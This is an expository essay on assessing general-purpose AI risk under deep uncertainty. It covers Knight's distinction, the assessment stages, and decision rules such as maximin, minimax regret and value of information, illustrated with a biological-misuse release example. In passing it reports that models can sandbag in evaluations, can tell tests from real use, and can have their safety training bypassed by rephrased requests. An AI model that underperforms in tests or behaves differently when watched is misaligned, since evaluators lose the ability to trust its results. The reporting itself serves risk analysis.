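# Risk assessment under deep uncertainty for general-purpose AI models

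## What deep uncertainty is and why AI models produce it

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely those outcomes are, or how to value them. The term comes from policy analysis, where researchers apply it to problems such as climate change and very large infrastructure projects. It also fits the risks of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Developers release new models faster than anyone can gather evidence about the old ones, and experts who look at the same test results disagree about the danger.

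### From Knight's uncertainty to deep uncertainty

The idea behind the term dates to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), in which the American economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The measurable kind was, in his view, "not in effect an uncertainty at all". A company that insures houses faces risk. It can't tell which house will burn, but it knows from long records roughly what share of houses burns each year and sets its premiums to match. A manufacturer launching a product with no predecessor has no such records. Knight used the distinction to explain why profit exists. A business can plan for a known chance as it plans for any other cost, so competition should eliminate the gain from bearing it. Only unmeasurable uncertainty can leave a lasting gap between what a firm pays and what it earns.

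Safety engineers, unlike Knight, call any combination of the probability and severity of harm a risk, whether or not anyone can quantify it. Writers on AI have adopted this usage, so much of what people call AI risk is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

Knight was concerned with missing probabilities. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes for the research institute RAND, uses a broader notion of uncertainty that covers both what experts do not know and what the parties to a decision cannot agree on. The parties can disagree about three things, and one example shows all three. Suppose a developer has trained a new model and worries that it might help someone build a biological weapon.

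People may disagree about how the world works. Some experts think that equipment, regulated materials and difficult laboratory procedures would still stop a novice who had perfect written advice, while others think that advice was a large part of what novices lacked. People may also disagree about probabilities, since nobody knows how many would try, or how many of those would make more progress with the model than without it. Finally, they may disagree about values. A model that plans experiments for a vaccine laboratory can also plan them for an attacker, and two people who agree on every fact about it can still differ on how much useful research to give up to make an unlikely catastrophe less likely.

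Some definitions of deep uncertainty leave out values. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* mentions only the likelihood of future events and the model that relates actions to consequences. *Managing deep uncertainty*, by the policy analyst Jan Kwakkel, adds the importance of the outcomes. The definition that includes values suits AI better, because people will still disagree about what matters even if further testing narrows their disputes about facts.

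Analysts often sort uncertainty into four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance. At level 1, the past is such a good guide that nobody bothers to measure the error, as with the daily post. At level 2, people can assign probabilities, as when choosing a queue in a supermarket. At level 3, they can describe a few plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is, and keeping an umbrella in the car is a sensible response. Deep uncertainty starts at level 4, where there are many plausible futures and analysts struggle to say which model, probabilities or values to use. At the far end of level 4, people know only that they do not know, and they cannot list the possible events, let alone weigh them. Assessors can at least debate the chance that an AI model helps someone make a known pathogen, but their assessment will omit any kind of harm that nobody has imagined.

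Climate researchers have disagreed for years about whether experts should withhold probabilities when the evidence is thin. Some argue that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future states of the climate, because nobody knows what emissions will be. Others answer that if experts refuse to give numbers, everyone else will supply their own, worse ones. This second argument has some force for AI as well, because a developer that releases a model is acting as if the chance of disaster were small enough, whether or not anyone wrote the figure down. That seems a good reason to state rough probabilities, though they deserve less trust than the ones an insurer calculates from fire records.

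### The stages of risk assessment

Risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong, analysing how likely and how severe it is, and judging whether that is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes these stages from the standards of the International Organization for Standardization and examines how well each one works for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Before the assessment, an organisation sets the scope and decides how much risk it would accept. If a risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats the stages.

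**Identification** means finding and describing sources of risk, the events they could cause, and the consequences. In the biological example, one source is the model's knowledge of virology. Others lie outside the model, including who can access it, what laboratory software it can operate, and whether anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. One event might be that a person with little training uses the model to find out why a procedure keeps failing. The consequences range from wasted materials to an epidemic. The developer also lists the controls already in place, such as filters that block dangerous questions. Ziosi and colleagues found that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover access to the model and the setting in which it is used less systematically.

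**Analysis** assigns a likelihood and a severity to each of these paths. For most developers, this stage consists largely of capability tests, such as questions that a working virologist would find hard. Some also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with the internet alone. Neither kind of test is enough to estimate how much more likely the model makes an attack. An analyst also needs estimates of how many people would try, where they usually fail, and how often the model would help them get past that point.

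**Evaluation** compares the result with the limit fixed at the start. American aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to no more than one in a billion flight-hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or some other action. A threshold is easier to check than a probability of harm, but it is only a proxy for the risk, and it tends to leave out how many attackers there are and what they want.

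The biological example is close to what happened in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to write, describes how three companies handled it. Anthropic's tests had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but the company released it under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show that it had. OpenAI activated extra safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. In the first two cases, the developer reached the evaluation stage without an estimate to evaluate and acted on its inability to rule out a danger, a kind of finding that has no obvious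 place in the standard procedure.

### Why general-purpose models are hard to assess

Part of the difficulty is that nobody can say in advance what these models will be used for. Older methods of finding hazards start from an intended use. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers look for departures from the designer's intent by asking what happens if a pipe has no flow, too much or too little. A general-purpose model has no single design intent to depart from. Other firms retrain it, connect it to tools and use it in sectors its developer never studied, so Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear who counts as its producer and who as its user. Even a trivial change in how people use a model can matter. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who bypassed safety training by phrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

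Developers also cannot say in advance what a model will be able to do. They can forecast its training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, which falls along a regular curve as they add data, computing power and size. But Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that developers cannot predict specific abilities from that curve, and they compare the arrival of a new ability to water freezing at a certain temperature. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had much the same structure as earlier models, but at its larger size it could learn a new task from a few examples. Later, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. Earlier models had solved 2%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for at least several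 years. A biosecurity team should not expect to forecast a model's laboratory skills any better, since a leading expert misjudged progress even in a field with clear right answers.

Developers can test a model once it exists, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and what they do in the world. Multiple-choice tests can inflate scores by rewarding shortcuts. Other tests miss harm that appears only in use. In one experiment, researchers tuned models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores hardly changed. Tests can also understate a model's ability if testers allow too few attempts or too little computing power, or provide poor tools. Experiments have shown that a model can also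 perform worse in a test than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging.

For biological weapons, the most informative experiment may also be illegal. Researchers risk breaking national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so they often measure how much a model helps with harmless stand-in tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. The results are mixed. By 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Early uplift studies had found little or no effect, though with small samples and perhaps unrepresentative participants. A later study, using models that lacked the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially on the stand-in tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether such evaluations overstate or understate the risk, so assessors don't know in which direction to correct the results.

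Accident records would help fill the gap in an older industry, but those for AI are short and skewed. Ziosi and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may reflect which incidents attracted attention more than which were most common or most harmful. The gravest scenarios, such as people losing control of an AI system, have no relevant history. Even a record without accidents would be weak evidence that new models are safe, because it would describe older and weaker ones.

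The safeguards are nearly as hard to judge as the danger. Engineers in established industries know roughly how often a valve or an alarm fails, but many of the protections around AI models are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. The limited evidence is discouraging. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the models of seven developers. Techniques that aim to remove dangerous knowledge from a model often only suppress it, and a determined user can recover it. The developer in the biological example must therefore estimate both how much the model could help an attacker and how much of that help would get past the filters, and an error in either estimate can make the overall risk assessment wrong, even if the other was made carefully.

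Finally, the system people use is not quite the one the developer tested, because someone may add tools or better instructions after release. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outsiders got a model to show greater hacking ability than its developer had measured beforehand. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. Deployment creates further risks that testing one model on its own is unlikely to reveal. Kolt and colleagues observe that a small defect in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it, so failures that seem independent may happen together.

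Not every AI risk is deeply uncertain. Analysts can study fake images and software vulnerabilities with fairly ordinary methods because there are plenty of documented cases. The biological example is harder because nearly all of the difficulties above apply to it.

### Predicting first, or looking for robust choices

The usual way to bring expertise into a decision is to predict, then act. Analysts forecast conditions, work out the best decision for that forecast, and check how sensitive the decision is to small errors. This works well when the forecast is sound. Most of the studies behind the Channel Tunnel's passenger forecasts ignored competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry companies. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel had still not carried as many passengers as predicted.

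Waiting for better predictions is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Kolt and colleagues add that the value of acting can fall as knowledge grows. For example, closing a border does the most good early in an epidemic, when the authorities know least about the disease.

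Researchers in decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) start with the available plans rather than predictions, and ask under what conditions each plan would fail. They then look for a robust plan, meaning one that performs acceptably across a wide range of assumptions. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when uncertainty is deep, advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. DMDU appeals partly because people can sometimes agree on a plan even when they disagree about what will happen.

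Suppose one adviser tells the developer that the new model has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to an attack, and another says one in a million (both figures are invented). If the decision depends on the number, the advisers must first resolve their disagreement, and they probably can't. They can still compare plans. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download and it proves more dangerous than the tests showed, nobody can recall it. With a filtered service, the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model if attackers get past them. Both advisers might accept the filtered service for now. However, the filters will block some legitimate researchers' questions, and if the second adviser is right, they will do so for very little benefit.

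The analysis also takes effort, which tends to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, there are many possible plans, and the system is too complex for experts to trace by intuition what each plan would lead to. An assessor with good records and only two options can manage without it.

Deep uncertainty affects three choices for anyone who assesses a general-purpose model. The first is which risks to prioritize. The same few testers have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so somebody has to decide whether a poorly understood danger should go ahead of a well-documented one. The second is how much to test before a release and how often to repeat the tests afterwards. The third is which methods to use. Benchmarks, expert probabilities, scenarios and stress tests of the release plan all take time, and each can mislead when its assumptions fail.

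## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown or disputed

Developers often have to decide whether to release a general-purpose model without a reliable estimate of the probability of harm. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which can conflict even in simple problems.

Suppose a developer can release a new model now, test it first, or hold it back. The payoff of each choice depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be. The numbers are invented and can represent money, lives or any other measure the developer is willing to use to compare outcomes.

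| Option | Safe | Moderately hazardous | Severely hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Test first | 8 | 5 | −5 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model is safe, the developer loses 2 through the delay from testing. If it is moderately hazardous, the developer finds the problem, fixes it and still gains. If it is severely hazardous, the developer has spent money on a model it can't sell. Using a single row for testing simplifies the problem, since a test's value depends on what it could reveal and whether the developer would act on the result.

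### Using one set of probabilities

The standard rule in economics is to maximize expected utility. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of option a in state s, and p(s) for the probability of that state. The expected utility of an option is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(a) = sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing new evidence. Suppose the developer's prior gives the moderate state a 10% chance and the severe state a chance of p. Releasing is then worth 8.5 − 110p, testing is worth 7.7 − 13p, and holding is worth 0. Releasing is best if p is below about 0.8%, testing is best if p is between about 0.8% and 59%, and holding is best if p is higher.

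Disagreement about the probability of the severe state changes the recommendation only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, here 0.8%. If one adviser says 0.1% and another says 0.0001%, both should recommend release, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Two advisers who say 0.5% and 1% should make different recommendations despite being much closer. It is therefore worth calculating the break-even probability before asking experts for estimates, because they may find it easier to agree on whether the probability is above or below 0.8% than on a specific figure.

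### Using no probabilities at all

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule for people who have no idea of the probabilities. Under **maximin**, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose a to maximize [min over s of u(a, s)]

The worst outcomes in the table are −100 for release, −5 for testing and 0 for holding, so the developer holds.

Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst case is. If the severe state had a chance of one in a billion, testing would be worth about 7.7 on average, but a developer following maximin would still hold the model back to avoid a loss of 5. The developer would do the same even if the payoff from testing a safe model rose from 8 to 8 million. Maximin can also fail to give any answer. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, note that in choices between treatments every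 policy often has the same worst case. The same could happen here if a rival's model would cause the disaster whatever the developer did, because all three options might then yield −100 in the severe state.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz softened the rule by taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, with more weight on the best outcome for a more optimistic decision-maker. In the table, the developer would release only if the weight on the best outcome were above about 98%, and would test if it were between about 38% and 98%. However, this rule ignores the moderate state, and the weight describes the developer's temperament rather than anything about the model.

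The statistician Leonard Savage suggested looking at regret instead, which is the gap between what an option yields in a given state and what the best available option would have yielded there. Under **minimax regret**, the developer picks the option whose largest regret is smallest:

R(a, s) = [max over b of u(b, s)] − u(a, s)

choose a to minimize [max over s of R(a, s)]

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
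|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Test first | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the developer now chooses to test the model. The rule is less one-sided than maximin because it counts lost benefits as well as harm, so holding back a safe model carries a regret of 10. Guggenberger and Huang describe growing interest in the rule among economists who study how to choose a treatment from limited data. They point out that a Bayesian who relies on a single prior may do badly if that prior is wrong. The main obstacle to using minimax regret is the amount of computation it requires. With 300 observations on each of two treatments, there are roughly 10 to the power 13,636 possible policies to compare, even after using symmetry to reduce the number. Their algorithm found a close approximation to the best policy in 51 minutes on a desktop computer.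 DMDU analysts also use regret to compare plans across large sets of simulated futures.

The choice can also change when a new option becomes available, even if the developer doesn't pick it. Suppose the developer could give the model only to a government laboratory that builds defences against attacks. This option yields −10 if the model is safe, −2 if it is moderately hazardous and 12 if it is severely hazardous. The best payoff in the severe state is now 12 instead of 0, so the largest regret rises to 112 for release, 17 for testing and 12 for holding. For the new option it is 20. The developer therefore switches from testing to holding, although the payoffs of both are unchanged.

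Anyone who controls the list of options can influence the result. A defender of the rule can answer that the laboratory option shows how much the developer could have gained in the severe state, and that this is a fair standard for judging the other options. Still, a developer that uses minimax regret should at least fix the list before calculating, and check whether its choice stays the same when it removes options it would never take. The rule also ignores probability, as maximin does. If testing yielded −15 instead of −5 in the severe state, the developer would hold, however unlikely that state was.

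### Ellsberg's urn

In most real decisions, the probabilities are only partly known. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a simple gamble with this feature. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its color wins $100.

Most people would rather bet on red than on black. Offered a second pair of bets, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each choice seems sensible, but no single set of probabilities fits both. The first choice suggests that red is more likely than black, while the second suggests the opposite, since yellow wins in both of those bets.

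People choose this way because they prefer odds they know. The chance of red is exactly one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. The chance of "black or yellow" is exactly two thirds, while that of "red or yellow" could be anything from one third to one. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. An assessor shows it by preferring a well-measured 1% chance of a data leak to an equally damaging new kind of attack whose chance is somewhere between 0 and 2%. Maximin and minimax regret cannot explain the preference, because every bet on the urn has the same best and worst outcomes.

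These choices also break the "sure-thing principle", which Savage had made central to expected utility theory. It holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect which one a person prefers. Ellsberg presented the bets to several leading theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Some, including Savage, kept their choices despite seeing that they conflicted with the axioms, which makes the pattern hard to dismiss as carelessness. Ellsberg thought the minority who preferred the unknown odds were no less reasonable.

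Ellsberg concluded that many people do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate. His own rule was a blend. The decision-maker calculates an option's expected utility on the best estimate, then its lowest expected utility on any reasonable set of probabilities, and averages the two according to their confidence in the estimate:

V(a) = c × EU on the best estimate + (1 − c) × lowest EU

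Suppose the developer's best estimate for the probability of the severe state is 0.5%, but anything from 0.1% to 5% seems reasonable. At 0.5%, release scores 7.95 and testing about 7.64. At 5%, release falls to 3.0 and testing only to 7.05. The developer should release only if its confidence in the best estimate, c, is above about 93%. A small doubt about the estimate is enough to change the decision because release is better by only about 0.3 at 0.5% but worse by about 4 at 5%.

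### Using a range of probabilities

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), dropped the best estimate and kept the range. Under **maxmin expected utility**, the decision-maker starts from a set C of priors, works out each option's expected utility under every prior in the set, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

V(a) = min over p in C of [sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)]

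With a 10% chance of the moderate state and a 0.1% to 5% chance of the severe state, the lowest expected values are 3.0 for release, 7.05 for testing and 0 for holding. The developer chooses testing because its lowest expected value is the highest of the three.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They weakened one of the usual axioms and added one about hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a person may be indifferent between betting on black and on yellow. If they toss a coin to decide which colour to back, their chance of winning is exactly one third whatever the urn contains. Under the new axiom, they may prefer the coin toss to either bet, but may not like it less.

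In the developer's case, only the top of the range affects the decision. The developer releases if the top is below about 0.8%, tests if it is between 0.8% and 59%, and holds if it is higher. Whoever decides which estimates are too extreme to include may therefore decide the outcome, so a developer using this rule should explain why its range stops where it does. If the range includes every possible probability, the rule becomes Wald's maximin.

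In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) argue that the set C need not contain every probability that the evidence allows. This is their reply to the objection that it is paranoid to judge every option by its least favourable probabilities. The set reflects a person's attitude to uncertainty as well as their information, so someone who knows only that the truth lies in a wide range may still act on a narrower one. This makes the rule less extreme but the set harder to interpret. Two developers with the same test results could use different ranges, and an outsider could not tell whether one knew more or was just more willing to take risks.

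The economist Truman Bewley proposed a more demanding alternative, the **unanimity rule**, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. In the table, both release and testing beat holding across the whole range from 0.1% to 5%, so the developer can rule out holding. Release and testing remain unranked, because release is better at the bottom of the range and testing at the top. For such cases, Bewley suggested staying with the status quo until another option is unanimously better. The choice then depends on what counts as the status quo, so developers who normally release at once could continue to do so, and those who normally test first could keep testing. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2010), Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues show that the two rules can work together on the same set of priors, with unanimity identifying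 the choices that every prior supports and maxmin settling the rest. An assessor could usefully report the two kinds of conclusion separately, since people who disagree about the probabilities should still accept anything that follows from unanimity.

Neither rule distinguishes a probability that one eccentric expert proposed from one that nearly everyone accepts. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, allow for this by giving each prior a weight, μ(p), and passing its expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

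V(a) = sum over p of μ(p) × φ(EU of a under p)

If φ is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as expected utility with the averaged probabilities. If φ bends downwards, losses in expected utility count more than equal gains, so the decision-maker dislikes options whose value depends heavily on which prior is right, which is called **smooth ambiguity aversion**. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities of success from several experts and has a view of how credible each expert is.

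Suppose the developer gives 90% credence to an adviser who puts the probability of the severe state at 0.1%, and 10% to one who puts it at 5%. The weighted average is 0.59%, so a developer indifferent to ambiguity would release. A common choice for φ is φ(x) = −(1/α)e^(−αx), where α measures aversion to ambiguity. With α at 0.1, release still scores slightly higher than testing, at 7.70 against 7.62, when both are converted back to the table's scale. With α at 1, release drops to 5.26, while testing falls only to 7.60. As α grows without limit, the result approaches that of maxmin expected utility.

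This rule separates the developer's beliefs (μ) from its dislike of not knowing (φ). However, someone must supply the weights, and advisers who disagree about a probability may also disagree about each other's credibility. The meaning of the weights is also open to question. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the rule from axioms and study the case in which the decision-maker believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. A developer can reasonably believe this about common failures, which will leave a record, but it is much harder to believe about a catastrophe that will happen once or not at all.

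### Starting from an estimate and asking how wrong it can be

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed another approach, called info-gap theory, from work on the reliability of mechanical structures. According to the Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision*, its central question is how much the data and models can err while the action still gives an adequate result. The decision-maker begins with a best estimate, q, and a minimum acceptable result, r. They then widen the range of error, h, around the estimate until the option stops being acceptable. The **info-gap robustness** of an option is the largest error it can tolerate:

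H(a) = the largest h for which the result of a is at least r at every value within h of q

Suppose the developer wants an expected payoff of at least 5 and estimates the chance of the severe state at 0.5%. Release meets that target up to a chance of about 3.2%, so the estimate can be 2.7 percentage points too low. Testing meets it up to about 20.8%, so the estimate can be more than 20 points too low. Holding never meets it. The developer therefore chooses testing, which leaves the most room for error in the estimate.

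The answer depends on how much the developer demands. If it demands at least 7.9, testing can never deliver that, and release can do so only if the estimate is too low by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. If it demands the full 7.95 that the estimate predicts for release, it has no room for error. Ben-Haim (2012) argues in *Doing Our Best* that under uncertainty people should therefore optimize robustness rather than performance, by settling for a good enough result and making it as safe from error as they can.

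The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of info-gap theory, points out in *Review 2-2022* (2022) that the calculation searches outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure. This is sensible if the truth is probably close to the estimate, but when uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be little more than a guess. If the true chance of the severe state were 10%, release would yield −2.5, and the developer could not tell this from a margin of 2.7 points. Sniedovich also shows that info-gap robustness is a form of Wald's maximin, applied to the area around the estimate instead of the whole range of possibilities.

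Ben-Haim replies that info-gap analysis, unlike an ordinary maximin calculation, does not require anyone to know the worst case. People may not know how bad things could get, but they usually know what result they need. Ben-Haim (2012) also argues that robust choices sometimes do well when judged by their probability of success. In the table, for example, testing yields at least 5 whenever release does, so testing is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the true probabilities are.

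That defence fails when one option becomes unacceptable as the probability rises and the other as it falls. Suppose light filters on a model are acceptable only if the chance of serious misuse is below 2%, and heavy filters are justified only if it is above 1%. Light filters look more robust if the developer's estimate is 1.2%, but heavy filters do if it is 1.8%, so the choice depends on an estimate the developer did not trust. Sniedovich's criticism is decisive in cases like this one. It has much less force in the original table, where testing is more robust than release at any estimate for which both are acceptable. It would help if developers reported the probability at which each option fails, as well as its distance from their estimate.

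### The case for a single prior

Many economists and statisticians think these alternatives are unnecessary. They argue that a single prior is always available, because people can work out their degrees of belief by asking which bets they would accept. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms behaves as if maximizing expected utility with one set of probabilities. Gilboa and Marinacci summarize the argument as saying that people who do not know the probabilities should adopt some, because they cannot satisfy the axioms otherwise.

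The decision analyst Howard Raiffa used a coin to argue against Ellsberg. Suppose a person prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". One ticket gives them the bet on red if a coin lands heads and the bet on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. A second ticket gives them the bet on black for heads and the bet on "red or yellow" for tails. The first ticket gives them the bet they prefer whichever way the coin lands, so it seems that they should prefer that ticket. But each ticket has exactly a one-half chance of winning, whatever colour comes out of the urn. Ellsberg replied that the coin had changed the problem by removing the unknown odds that people were trying to avoid.

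Ambiguity aversion can also cost money when decisions come in a sequence. Suppose someone holds the bet on "red or yellow" and pays $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow". They then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win and they have wasted $1. If it is not, it must be red or black. The chance of red is now at least one third, while the chance of black could still be zero, so they pay another $1 to change back. Either way, they would have been better off keeping the original bet.

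This objection is serious, but people can avoid such reversals by choosing a whole plan at the start and sticking to it. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider also found a restriction on the set of priors that prevents them, provided that people know in advance the order in which information will arrive. A developer that tests first can similarly protect itself by writing down which results would lead to release before it sees them.

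A more basic objection to the Bayesian approach is that its axioms do not determine which prior to adopt. Gilboa and Marinacci describe a couple in their seventies who enter their medical details into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The estimates range from 25% to 53% for the husband and from 11% to 27% for the wife, even though medicine has plenty of data on heart disease. A developer estimating the risk of a new kind of attack has far less data. Gilboa and Marinacci think it is more rational to admit that one does not know the probability than to base an important decision on an arbitrary number.

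Giving every state an equal chance doesn't solve the problem, because the best choice then depends on how the states are divided. If each of the three states in the table has a chance of one third, testing has the highest average payoff, about 2.7. But the developer could just as well divide the severe state into a biological attack, a cyberattack and loss of control, with the same payoffs in each. Testing then averages −0.4 across the five equally likely states, and the developer should hold, although the model itself is the same.

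Savage's axioms are a good check on consistency, but an observer can infer a probability from a decision even if there was no good evidence for that probability. It seems sensible to calculate expected utility across the range of defensible priors. If the same option is best under all of them, there is no need to choose between the rules. If the best option depends on the prior, the developer should say how cautious it chose to be, since no further calculation can settle that.

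### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting under uncertainty in law and public policy. It calls for precautions if an activity might cause serious enough harm and the evidence for this passes some threshold short of proof. Versions of the principle differ mainly in how much evidence they require and how strong the precautions must be.

Under the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rule is modest enough that anyone who maximizes expected utility could accept it. Applied to the table, it supports testing, which gives up little to avoid a very large loss. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. A developer that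 had to prove the severe state impossible could not release the model untested, and probably could not release it after testing either. In practice it would hold the model back, as under maximin.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator that delays a new drug protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. If the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm, it forbids both the activity and a ban on it. Sunstein argues that people miss this when they look only at prominent dangers.

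The same is true of AI models. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Suppose attackers will soon have a similar model from another source. If the developer holds its own model back, defenders go without it, and holding might yield −8 in the severe state. The original table put this payoff at 0 because it left out any harm from holding, so holding looked safe. With −8 instead, testing has the least bad worst case, at −5, so even a strict follower of maximin would test.

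In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls maximin a bad rule for regulation in general but describes four situations in which it may be attractive. The worst case may be terrible and fairly likely, or very unlikely but so terrible that the expected loss is still large. In both situations, an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would recommend the same precaution. The probabilities may also have "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than a bell curve would suggest. Or regulators may face uncertainty in Knight's sense and be unable to assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein urges caution about using maximin if the precaution is very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. New technologies sometimes offer a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit, which maximin leaves out because it compares options only by their worst cases.

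These conditions are useful because they apply to each precaution separately. By testing instead of releasing at once, the developer gives up 2 if the model is safe and cuts its loss from 100 to 5 if the model is severely hazardous. This is a good exchange even without a reliable probability, unless the developer is very confident that the severe state is very unlikely. By holding instead of testing, the developer gives up 8 if the model is safe and 5 if it is moderately hazardous, to avoid a loss of 5 if it is severely hazardous. Here the worst case is mild and the precaution sacrifices a lot, so the argument for maximin is weak. If testing could itself lead to a disaster, for example because thieves might steal the model in the meantime, the table should show a much larger loss for testing, and the case for holding would be stronger.

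## When uncertainty makes a risk more urgent to assess

The developer in the last example had only one danger to test for, but real developers face several and have to choose which to assess first. Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to that choice, because some unknowns would not affect any decision and available tests cannot reduce others.

### What a test is worth

Decision analysts judge a test by its **value of information**, which is how much they expect the test to improve the outcome of a decision. Suppose a developer must release a model or withhold it. With invented numbers, release yields 10 if the model is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and withholding yields 0. If the chance of danger is p, release yields 10 − 110p on average, so the developer should release if p is below about 9%.

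The easiest case is a perfect test, which always reveals the truth. The **expected value of perfect information** (EVPI) compares someone who will learn the truth before choosing with someone who has to choose without it:

EVPI = [sum over s of p(s) × max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of [sum over s of p(s) × u(a, s)]

Suppose releasing a safe model has a value of 10, releasing a dangerous one has a value of −100, and withholding a model has a value of 0. If the chance of danger is 5%, a developer without a test releases the model, for an expected value of 4.5. With a perfect test, the developer would release the model only if it were safe, which raises the expected value to 9.5. The perfect test is therefore worth 5, and no real test can be worth more than that.

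Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models but also flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models with a 5% chance of danger, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 40 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous and the developer should withhold it. Of the 865 models that pass, only 10 are dangerous, or about 1.2%, so the developer should release those. The average payoff rises from 4.5 to 7.55, which makes the test worth about 3. In general, where r stands for a result of the test:

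Value of a test = [sum over r of P(r) × max over a of EU(a given r)] − max over a of EU(a)

If the chance of danger is 0.1%, the same test has no value, because even a flagged model would have a 0.8% chance of being dangerous and the developer should release it anyway. The test also has no value at 50%, because a model that passed would still be too dangerous to release.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass | Value of this test | Value of a perfect test |
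|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5% | Release | 30% | 1.2% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 9.1% | Either | 44% | 2.2% | 6.4 | 9.1 |
| 20% | Withhold | 67% | 5.3% | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 50% | Withhold | 89% | 18% | 0 | 5.0 |

The pattern arises because each result can move the odds only so far. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (80% divided by 10%), and a pass divides them by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%). The test can change the decision only if one of these results moves the odds across the break-even point, which happens when the chance of danger before the test is between about 1.2% and 31%.

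Advisers can agree to run a test without agreeing on the probability. If one says 5% and another says 12%, they disagree about whether to release the model untested, but both should want the test, which is worth about 3 to the first and 5.5 to the second.

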